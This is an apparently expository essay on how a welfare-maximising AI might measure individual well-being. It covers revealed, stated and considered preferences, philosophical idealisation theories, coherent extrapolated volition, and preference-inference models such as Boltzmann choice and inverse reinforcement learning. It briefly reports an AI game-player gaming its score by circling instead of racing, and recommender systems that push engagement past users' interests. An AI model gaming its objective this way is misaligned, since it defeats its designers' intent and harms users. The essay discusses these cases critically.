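# Measuring individual well-being for a welfare-maximising AI system: revealed, stated and considered preferences

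## What the system has to measure

A welfare-maximising system is an automated system that chooses the actions it predicts will leave people, taken together, best off. It tries to raise well-being, or welfare, which is how good a person's life is for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good and may help those who receive it, whether or not it is good for the giver. Well-being can describe a whole life or part of one, and it can be negative, as it is for someone in terrible and permanent pain.

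The scheme is older than AI. Some economists compare tax policies by the total utility each would produce, and James Mirrlees defends this practice in his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the idea to AI. Their ideal benchmark for a system that serves society is a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one score, though they concede that this ideal cannot be achieved in practice.

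In its simplest form the system works as follows. For each action *a* open to it, it predicts a level of well-being w_i(a) for every person *i*. It adds the levels up,

W(a) = Σ w_i(a),

and takes the action with the highest W. Other rules are possible, such as extra weight for the worst off, but they need the same w_i as their input. Sen and Williams object that this way of judging outcomes discards everything about people except their utility, so that persons count no more than individual petrol tanks do in the figures for national petrol consumption. They meant this as a moral criticism of utilitarianism. It is also a fair description of an engineering constraint: whatever matters about a person has to get into w_i, because the system has nowhere else to put it.

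The system has only an estimate of w_i, equal to the true level plus an error, and it maximises that estimate. An error that is the same for every action does not affect its choice, but an error that varies biases it towards the actions the measure overrates. Suppose three actions would produce true totals of 100, 95 and 60, and the measure overstates them by 0, 2 and 45. The estimates are then 100, 97 and 105, so the system picks the worst action. With only the first two available it would have chosen correctly, so a measure can work well on familiar options and then fail once the system finds new ones. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the general point that an objective can be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum. His small-scale example is an artificial player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to get a high score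 by going round in circles and never finished the race.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable.

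Desire theories say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They easily handle the experience machine objection, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating it. But people can want things that are terrible for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who, furious that his mother has barred him from a nightclub, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Objective list theories avoid this problem by naming things that are good for people, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not they want them. Critics find this approach élitist, and it requires someone to decide what goes on the list.

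Economists mostly work with preferences, for reasons that have as much to do with measurement as with philosophy. John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives two reasons. Preferences let economists drop an outdated psychology in which people do everything for pleasure, and other people can observe someone's choices but not their happiness. Harsanyi also makes the philosophical argument that people want actual money, success and love, and would not settle for a convincing illusion of them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children, for example, mainly want the children to be happy, and any pleasure the parents get from it is secondary.

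AI designers have largely followed the economists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds that the preference-based approach dominates the theory and practice of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. A standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward function to people's choices between alternative outputs and then trains the model to score highly on it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and finds that most never define "values" and use preferences as a stand-in. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues collected the papers by following citations from four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in the title. This tilts the sample towards preference-based work, but it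 is still good evidence about the most-cited papers.

Well-being is not the same thing as getting what one prefers. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons: people hold false beliefs, and some of their preferences are not about themselves. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, adds that a perfectly rational person might prefer to suffer some harm in another's place, and would be no better off for getting their way. He also discusses Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober, so her choice reflects the promise as well as her tastes.

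*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes the claim that well-being consists in satisfying preferences from the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of well-being. The weaker claim is enough for designing a measure, but the designer then has to say when preferences are good evidence.

### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. In the textbook version, which DesRoches (2020) sets out, Joe reveals a preference for x over y if he picks x when he could have had y. His choices are consistent if they never also reveal a preference for y over x. On this view, the best option for Joe is the one he chooses.

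A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, including a choice in a hypothetical question. What people say they want can differ from what they choose, even in small matters. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users requested truthfulness more often than any other quality, yet they sometimes picked the answers with more errors. They may still care about truth as much as they claim, because they may not have noticed the errors.

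A considered preference is what a person would prefer after adequate information and reflection. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) bases rational choice on considered preferences and requires them to show both in what people do and in the attitudes they express. The most demanding versions, called full-information accounts, define a considered preference as what a person would prefer if they knew everything relevant.

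Harsanyi's chapter in Sen and Williams draws the classic distinction between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones that show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social utility to count only true preferences. He thought this still respected the person, because their own wants remain the final test of what is good for them.

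In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would treat it and medicine B would not, but Ron believes the opposite and prefers B. His informed preference, the later name for much the same idea, is for A. Asking Ron would not reveal this, because he would say he prefers B, just as he would choose it. The paper therefore classes both choices and verbal statements as "actual preferences", and treats informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Any measure of considered preference is therefore an estimate.

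Harsanyi did not count every true preference, however. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when a fully informed person would still have them. This exclusion is the theorist's moral judgement about which preferences should count.

The same distinctions turn up in AI under other names. Gabriel lists six things with which an AI system could be aligned:

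| Target | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
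| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone must correct the observed data, and self-harming aims can survive the correction |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Trade-offs between people, and their rights, need further principles |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone must decide which values, and whose |

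The table lists well-being separately from revealed and informed preferences, so a system that measures welfare through preferences is pursuing one target with data about another. The choice of technique can determine which kind of preference it uses, sometimes without anyone deliberately choosing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, to revealed preferences, and methods that try to strip out cognitive biases to informed preferences. Gabriel favours the last row, so for him a system that only maximised welfare would leave out things that matter, such as justice and rights.

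### From rankings to amounts

A welfare-maximising system has to add up amounts of well-being, but a preference only ranks outcomes. Utility is a number that represents a person's preference for an outcome. It can be ordinal, which records only the ranking, or cardinal, which also measures how much more the person prefers one outcome to another.

Ordinal utility records only the order of a person's preferences, so adding it across people is meaningless. If Ana prefers a new park to a new library, we can give the park 2 and the library 1, or the park 10 and the library 1, and both pairs are correct. Ben prefers the library, so we give the library 2 and the park 1. With Ana's first pair, the totals tie at 3 each. With her second, the park wins by 11 to 3, though nothing about Ana has changed.

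Cardinal utility also records the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The usual method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. It assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome and 1 to the best. A middling outcome then has utility *p* if the person finds getting it for certain exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. The method needs orderly preferences, and a clear ranking is not always enough. For example, a person who would not accept the smallest loss of health for any amount of money has a clear ranking, but no utility function can represent it.

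Critics, including John Rawls, complained that such numbers measure only a taste for gambling. In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Harsanyi answers with the example of a man who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is 200 times the stake, but the man must value winning it about 1,000 times as much as he minds losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. On this view, the gamble shows how much the car matters to him. That works for the man who needs the car, but someone who buys the ticket because the draw is exciting would get the same number.

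Harsanyi also used these utilities to justify adding them across people. If each person's preferences and a moral observer's preferences meet the usual conditions of rationality, and the observer prefers A to B whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers B, then the observer must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them requires comparisons between people.

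### Ninety minutes, thirty or forty-five

The choice of reading can greatly change what the system measures, as in this invented case. Nadia spends 90 minutes a night on a video feed. When a friend asks, she says that 30 would be about right. She then keeps a diary for a week, noting what she watches and what she would otherwise have done, and settles on 45. The diary shows that she spends the first part of the evening on cooking clips that she uses and jokes that she sends to her sister, and that most of the remaining viewing time replaces sleep.

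Now let a system control when the feed stops playing. If it goes by her behaviour, it will keep the videos coming for 90 minutes. If it goes by her first answer it stops at 30, and if it goes by the diary it stops at 45. To put rough numbers on the differences, suppose that her loss grows with the square of the distance from her best evening, counted in quarter-hours:

| Reading the system uses | Minutes it gives her | Loss if 90 is best | Loss if 30 is best | Loss if 45 is best |
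|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | 90 | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Stated | 30 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Considered | 45 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each system scores a perfect zero on its own measure, so its results could not show that it chose the wrong interpretation.

The table understates how badly the revealed reading can do, because it assumes that the system takes 90 minutes as Nadia's ideal and stops there. Much work on recommender systems makes a cruder assumption. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers define the task as showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, and presume that this is what they find most rewarding. Nothing in that objective would make a system stop at 90 minutes. If a new mix of videos could hold Nadia for 150 minutes, the error in w_i would lead the system to count the extra hour as a gain and aim for it, although by the standard of her diary the loss would rise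 from 9 to 49.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or acting on their values. A platform could aim at long-term returns or at enriching its users instead of engagement, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes that such aims often depend on states of mind that the platform can only infer from behaviour.

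Nadia's answer of 45 came after one week of one kind of reflection, and a second week might change it, so it isn't correct by definition either. Her 90 minutes may also be partly right, if she enjoys the feed more than she likes to admit and said 30 because it sounded respectable. No formula would have produced 45 from the other two numbers, whose average is 60.

Anyone who wants to assign a defensible w_i to Nadia's evenings therefore has to work through several steps in order. They first set the standard by saying what information and how much reflection would make her answer count. Then they gather evidence from her behaviour and her statements, and correct it by working out which of the 90 minutes were a mistake and which she wanted. Next, they ask her to reflect, using the diary or something like it. Millions of users will not keep diaries, so the system has to predict what they would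 have concluded after reflecting. It also has to compare Nadia's gain from an earlier night with what other people stand to gain or lose. Finally, someone has to check the result for signs that the feed has been training Nadia to want more of it, and for the designers' own opinions about how people should spend an evening.

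## Deciding what counts as a considered preference

Nadia settled on 45 minutes after a week of keeping a diary. A designer who uses that answer as the standard for her evenings needs a reason for stopping after a week, and for giving her a diary instead of, say, a lecture on sleep. Philosophers call this choice of improved conditions an idealisation. It specifies what a person would know, how well they would reason, and what they would have experienced or imagined before their preference counts. A different idealisation can give a different w_i. More data will not correct a bad idealisation, because the idealisation determines what the system is meant to predict.

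### From a perfect forecast to an informed desire

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that if we explain a person's good in terms of desire, we must mean what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like, not what they actually desire. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes the passage and gives two cases that show its appeal. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. The pineapple case shows why Sidgwick wanted the forecast to be emotional, since a full chemical analysis of the fruit would not make anyone want to eat it.

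Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called it cognitive psychotherapy, although a person can do it without a therapist. The person confronts a desire with the relevant information by picturing that information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, any of which could bring in values from outside. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process or emerge from it, and irrational if the process would extinguish it.

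Brandt applied this test even to things that people want for their own sake, with some odd results. Sennett describes an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends, and still can't stop drinking. If his craving survives full knowledge of all this, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted the implication, and wrote that some desires become so firmly fixed at an early age that nothing will remove them. This need not ruin a welfare measure, because the man presumably wants his family back too, and that desire would also survive and may be stronger than the craving. But Brandt's test only sorts desires into rational and irrational, so the designer would need some other way to weigh them.

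James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) sets a less demanding standard. Roberto Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* draws on Griffin to define informed preferences as those people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options and circumstances, which real people can sometimes do. However, as Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) points out, Griffin also thought it reasonable to desire only what is valuable. If so, information helps because it lets people see what is worth wanting, and a designer who follows Griffin needs some independent idea of what is worth wanting.

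### Why Railton needs two selves

Read literally, Sidgwick's and Brandt's tests depend on what the improved person would want. This goes wrong whenever the improvement changes what the person needs. Take someone who has never studied a subject they would find fascinating. Their fully informed self already knows the subject and has no use for a course on it, so the tests imply that the course is worth nothing to the actual person. In a similar case from Shemmer, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and wants difficult problems to work on, but that desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

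In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) therefore distinguishes two versions of a person. A is the actual person, and A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in choosing means to his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's actual circumstances. On this account, the course is good for A, because A+ can see that A lacks the knowledge.

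The structure also prevents the opposite mistake of treating whatever A+ wants for himself as good for A. Suppose A+ has tasted many wines, developed a fine palate and come to want expensive bottles for himself. He knows that A would not enjoy such a bottle enough to justify the price, so he does not want A to want one. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) discusses Railton's own example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those.

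The exact wording of the question to A+ matters. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, gives an example in which A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before, and A+ shares this desire. If we ask A+ what he would want if he found himself in A's condition, he will say he would want to die, because A's ordinary intelligence would be a steep decline for him, even though A himself has not declined.

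The post gives two fixes, which it credits at least partly to the philosopher Liz Harman. One is to hold the content of the desire fixed, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. The other is to ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. Anyone who simulated an adviser by questioning a language model could make the same mistake, because "what would you want if you became her?" and "what do you want, supposing that you are her?" can have different answers.

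A+ must also wish A well. Otherwise he could be like Shemmer's John, who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often because it would suit John. If A+ wanted hard work for A and leisure for himself, we would not conclude that hard work is good for A. But requiring A+ to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote their well-being, which is what the theory set out to define. Shemmer tries a weaker condition, that somebody A has good reason to trust could see the justification for the advice. The circularity would also be a practical problem in a measuring system, because if designers tell a simulated adviser to want whatever is best for Nadia, the adviser has to use some idea of what is best, and that idea becomes part of w_i.

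### Five settings

These proposals leave a designer with at least five things to set, and there are reasons both to set each one high and to keep it low.

| Setting | Why set it high | Why keep it low |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | One missing fact might have reversed the preference | Nobody can absorb everything |
| Errors removed | Contradictory preferences may not yield a usable number | An adviser with unlimited powers of reasoning may have little in common with the person |
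| Experiences imagined | A description may not convey what an option is like | An experience can change the person who is judging it |
| Time allowed | First answers may not last | People need answers while they can still use them |
| Change in values | People can discover that they cared about the wrong things | Information can change values without giving a reason to change them |

Railton requires full factual information, but others have asked for much less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately. In Williams's best-known case, a man wants to drink what he thinks is gin but is in fact petrol, and he needs only that one belief corrected. Don Loeb, himself a critic of full-information theories, gives the argument for requiring more. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the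 debate by the writer gwern, quotes Loeb's objection that limiting people to the science of their own day would make what is good for them depend implausibly on when they lived.

The setting for values is the hardest to defend, whatever level is chosen. The blog post on Railton asks us to suppose that learning all the facts about snails would make people want to count blades of grass. Its author thinks this would reveal a bug in human psychology and nothing about what is good for us. A commenter replies that grass-counting would be good for creatures with such minds, but that we have little reason to think ours are like that. In Shemmer's more realistic example, a person's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks the informed self cannot justifiably want this if converting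 would be unreasonable for the actual person. He admits that a theory with this restriction clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being.

The setting can change the result. Suppose Nadia would choose 30 minutes of the feed after a sleep clinic showed her how tiredness affects her, 60 after a fortnight without the feed, because she misses the jokes, and none after a year's silent retreat. Under the loss rule used earlier, stopping the feed at 45 minutes gives a loss of 1 if we use her choice after the clinic or the fortnight, and 9 if we use her choice after the retreat. The retreat gives her the most time to reflect, but it may also make her a different sort of person.

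### Could one adviser know every life?

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Loeb and Connie Rosati all attacked the most demanding of these settings, doubting that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every life open to them. Brandt's request for vivid information already raises one difficulty, because a hospital can present the same risk of cancer as a percentage, a scan or a conversation with a dying patient, and each might leave a person with a different desire.

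Sobel (1994) asked how an adviser could learn what all the possible lives are like. Reading about them would not convey the experience, so the adviser has to live them. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, its memories of earlier lives change what the later ones are like. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers many first kisses can't have another, or know what one would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, its judgements may differ over time, and it needs some way of combining them. Sobel concluded that the full-information approach was unworkable.

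Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a further argument, about character. Rosati holds that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity to them is harder than choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, whereas trying an ice cream does not alter your tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so adaptable that it had no settled personality of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

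Another reply, in *Against utilitarianism*, is that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes. If we allow mistakes, it matters less that the adviser sometimes contradicts itself or lacks some experience. The summary also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and use points to settle ties and cycles, so that the ranking is accurate without being perfectly precise. A reader adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we could call the two lives incomparable.

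These replies work well for small decisions, such as when Nadia's videos should stop, because nobody has to compare all her possible lives to make them. The replies work less well for decisions such as having children or entering a monastery, where the choice affects what kind of person someone becomes. A system that can shape a whole childhood would have to address this problem, although one that can only influence how people spend their evenings could ignore it.

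Rosati also argues that the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to the person they concern. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and so may want her to stop. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati thinks the theory is especially weak on what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives.

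Zhuang turns a similar worry into a trilemma, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If outsiders cannot tell whether the informed David would want him to go, the theory explains what is good for David by what David thinks is good for him. If they can tell because David already loves music, what is good for him depends on his present state of mind. If they can tell only because the informed David would come to love music, that future love gives the actual David no reason to go.

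Only the last possibility should worry the designer of a welfare measure. Zhuang is arguing against Railton's claim that facts about a person's good are independent of what that person thinks, but a designer can let w_i depend on whether David likes music. Railton had a partial answer to the last possibility too. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, notes his view that the actual person's dispositions determine what A+ would want. If David is already disposed to love music, the informed David's preference draws on a fact about the actual David.

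### Why idealise at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer improved desires to actual ones. He compares desires to a watch, as Sobel explains in the 2009 paper. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge it. Likewise, Enoch argues, improving desires makes sense if they track an independent fact about what is good for us, but not if they determine what is good for us. He suspects that theorists idealise because relying on actual desires leads to answers that the theorists already know are wrong.

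Sobel replies that people who want something on the basis of a false picture do not, in a sense, want the thing itself. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, which is not available. The forecast gives her facts about what the options are like, and her own desires then determine which is better for her. Sobel compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the tester cleanses the person's palate and varies the order of the flavours without having any view about which should win. Sobel also points out that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

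This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it makes the forecast the whole point of idealising. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses its best justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee a perfect forecast. Yet he argued in 1994 that nobody could have such a forecast of every life, and he still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available. One way to reconcile these positions is to treat accuracy as a matter of degree, so that each correction is worth making because it improves the forecast, even if the series of corrections has no end. A designer would then correct Nadia's beliefs about sleep but would have no reason to send her on the retreat, unless it helped her to see what her evenings are really like.

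### Constituting welfare or indicating it

Fumagalli defends this middle ground, which he calls "informed" preference satisfaction. In his version, information and consistency come in degrees, and the right amount can vary with the person and the choice. He considers it untenable to require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which he calls "ideal" preference satisfaction. The arguments of Sobel, Loeb and Rosati are about full information, so they don't apply to his theory. But the designer still has to decide how much information and consistency are enough.

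Fumagalli answers five objections. Critics say the theory assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, which he denies. They also say that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences from inconsistent choices. He replies that inconsistency is rarely widespread enough to prevent this, and that analysts can often use a person's consistent choices and check them against other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that shows whether someone looked at all the options. Others object that economists mean several things by "preference", or that desires or brain data would make a better foundation. Fumagalli thinks different uses can call for different concepts, and that the proposed replacements have just as many problems.

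Where the evidence conflicts, he accepts a range. Suppose Nadia would pay £6 a month for an automatic cut-off when asked one way and £10 when asked another. We can then say that the cut-off is worth more to her than something she values at £4 a month, but not whether it is worth more than something she values at £8. A system that must choose between the cut-off and the £8 option needs more evidence or a rule for breaking ties.

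The remaining objection, made by Hausman and McPherson, is that satisfying a preference, however well informed, does not make anyone better off. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare instead. If people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them, their preferences reliably indicate their welfare, whichever theory of welfare is true. On this view, Enoch's puzzle disappears because preferences are like the watch. We inform people for the same reason that we charge the battery, to get a more accurate reading.

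Fumagalli objects that it is hard to tell whether preferences indicate welfare without a theory of what welfare is, and he notes that Hausman admits people often fail to meet the two conditions. Hausman answers that we already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives better, and can use this knowledge without a complete theory. Fumagalli replies that such general knowledge doesn't help where theories of welfare disagree. But his own defence faces a related difficulty, because he argues that satisfying informed preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs", which sounds like a claim that preferences are good evidence of welfare. He can say that the payoffs are the person's own goals, but then he needs to explain why those goals count before they are informed.

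For a designer, the choice between the two views matters most when other evidence conflicts with a considered preference. Suppose Nadia sticks to 45 minutes but is exhausted and low every morning. If informed preferences constitute her welfare, her exhaustion matters only if she would change her mind after taking it fully into account. If they are only evidence of her welfare, the system can weigh her tiredness against her answer and conclude that 30 minutes would be better. The evidential view is safer in that it does not treat the output of any one procedure as correct by definition, but more dangerous in that it lets a system overrule someone who has all the facts and has thought about them.

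### Leaving the idealisation to a machine

The best-known proposal to have an AI carry out the idealisation is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, published in 2004. He wanted a goal that would be safe to give to an extremely powerful AI. He suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and should extrapolate them in the way that people would wish. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the people whose volition it is supposed to be.

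All five settings are high here, including the one for values. *Against utilitarianism* suggests that objections to full-information theories may therefore apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, though gwern argues that limits on human minds need not apply to a sufficiently powerful machine. That may answer Loeb's objection that learning enough would take lifetimes. It is a weaker answer to Rosati's, because extra computing power does not settle which of several possible characters should judge. Letting people choose how to extrapolate their own wishes does not help either, because the AI has to start with some version of those people and some way of asking them.

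Coherent extrapolated volition also differs from a welfare measure because it gives humanity's shared wish about what the AI should do, not a level of well-being for each person. That wish might even be that no AI should maximise welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from preferences. They argue that a ranking of outcomes loses much of the meaning of human values. Someone might refuse a job because taking it would be disloyal, but the ranking would record only that they preferred to stay. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them, and a utility function cannot represent this. The standard theory of rational choice, in which people should maximise expected utility, also does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose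 assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards.

This is a good reason to limit what a welfare-maximising system decides, or not to build one. It is less helpful to someone who has to produce a w_i anyway, because a standard of good conduct for an assistant does not measure how well off Nadia is. But the point about incommensurable values does apply to the measure. If Nadia cannot rank her sleep against staying close to her sister, a precise number for her well-being depends on a comparison that the system made up.

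### Which settings can researchers test?

Researchers can test the lower settings on real people. They can give half of a group an extra fact, such as how much sleep each of them loses, and see whether their preferences differ from those of the other half. They can show people a contradiction in their choices and ask whether they want to resolve it. They can extend a diary from one week to eight and check when the answers stop changing. They can also easily arrange some experiences, such as tasting pineapple or spending a fortnight without a video feed.

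Brandt wanted his test to stay within such limits. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated exposure "would actually diminish it", and objects that "would" still refers to something that has not happened. The objection is fair, but it matters less once somebody runs the procedure. The result is then an observation about the people who took part and a prediction about everyone else, which researchers can check by putting more people through the same procedure.

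No experiment can reach the top of the scale. Nobody can receive all the facts, and an answer that holds steady for eight weeks might change in the ninth. Nor can anyone live through two different childhoods or have a first kiss twice. Researchers can also observe that a person's values have changed, but they cannot test whether the change was an improvement. After her year of silence, Nadia might say she is glad to have lost interest in the feed, but the retreat will also have shaped the values behind that judgement.

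## Inferring preferences from what people do

Once designers have chosen an idealisation, they need evidence of what people would prefer under it, and most of their evidence is behaviour. Nadia kept her diary for a week, but her app records every clip she watches, skips or sends to her sister. Economists and computer scientists have several ways of turning such records into utilities, each of which requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

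### Samuelson's consistency condition

Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference theory in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without guessing what shoppers were thinking. His theory requires that someone who buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y never buys y when they could have afforded x. Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

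Suppose coffees cost £2 and cakes cost £1, and a shopper spends £9 on four coffees and a cake. One coffee and four cakes would have cost only £6, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the basket with more coffee. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £9 on one coffee and four cakes, although the other basket would now cost £6. No fixed preference between the baskets explains both purchases. The shopper may have been careless, or may have had a guest who likes cake, so the test also assumes that tastes and circumstances stay the same.

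If a person's purchases never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of baskets, an economist can construct a utility function that the person acts as if they were maximising. The function is only ordinal, so a system cannot add it to anyone else's. Consistency also does not show that the choices are good for the person, since someone could consistently order a second dessert at every dinner and regret it every time.

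### Getting amounts from noise

Real diners order a second dessert on some nights and not on others, even from the same menu. The noisy-choice model allows for this by making choices a matter of probability:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

Here u is utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the option with higher utility. If β is 0, they choose at random. If the utility difference is 1, they pick the better option 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. Researchers also call this model Boltzmann rationality, and developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

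The model yields amounts as well as a ranking, because it treats the rate of apparent mistakes as a measure of how close the options are. Rearranging the formula gives

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)).

A diner who takes the second dessert 8 times in 10 chooses it with odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the utility difference is +1.39 if β = 1 and +0.69 if β = 2. The choices determine only the product of β and the utility difference, so the analyst needs another source for one of them. This matters when the system adds up different people's utilities. If it sets β to 1 for everyone, it will assign larger utility differences to a careful chooser than to a careless one who cares just as much.

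### Sequences of actions

Some actions only make sense as part of a plan. Someone who walks past a bakery two minutes from home to reach another ten minutes away presumably does not value the extra walking for itself. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in a 2000 paper, infers a reward function from whole sequences of actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the person is assumed to act to get a high total.

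The analyst first describes the situations the person can be in, the actions available in each, and where those actions lead. The analyst then proposes a reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would behave, and adjusts the rewards until that behaviour matches what the person did. For the walker, the distant bakery's bread must be worth at least eight more minutes of walking each way.

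Early versions looked for the rewards under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers now use a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, which applies the noisy-choice model to whole sequences of actions and treats those with higher total reward as more probable. This method handles occasional mistakes well but not habitual ones. If the walker always goes to a distant bakery because they have never noticed the nearby one, the analyst will conclude from months of walks that the walker strongly prefers the distant bakery.

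Reward functions are attractive for measuring welfare because they apply to new situations. If the distant bakery closed, a system that merely copied the walker would have no basis for predicting their response. A system with a reward function could predict what they would do instead and how much worse off the closure would leave them, provided that the function describes what they want.

### Eight desserts in ten

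The estimate of +1.39 for the diner relies on the assumption that only well-being affects the choice. Suppose instead that a second dessert leaves the diner worse off by 1, but the sight of the trolley adds a temptation of 2.39. The total is −1 + 2.39 = 1.39, so the model again predicts 8 desserts in 10. Alternatively, the diner might want the dessert more than their choices show, and sometimes refuse it out of embarrassment.

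| Gain in well-being from the dessert | Other influence on the choice | Predicted rate | Average effect of offering it, per dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.00 | −1.61 (embarrassment) | 80% | +2.40 |
| +1.39 | none | 80% | +1.11 |
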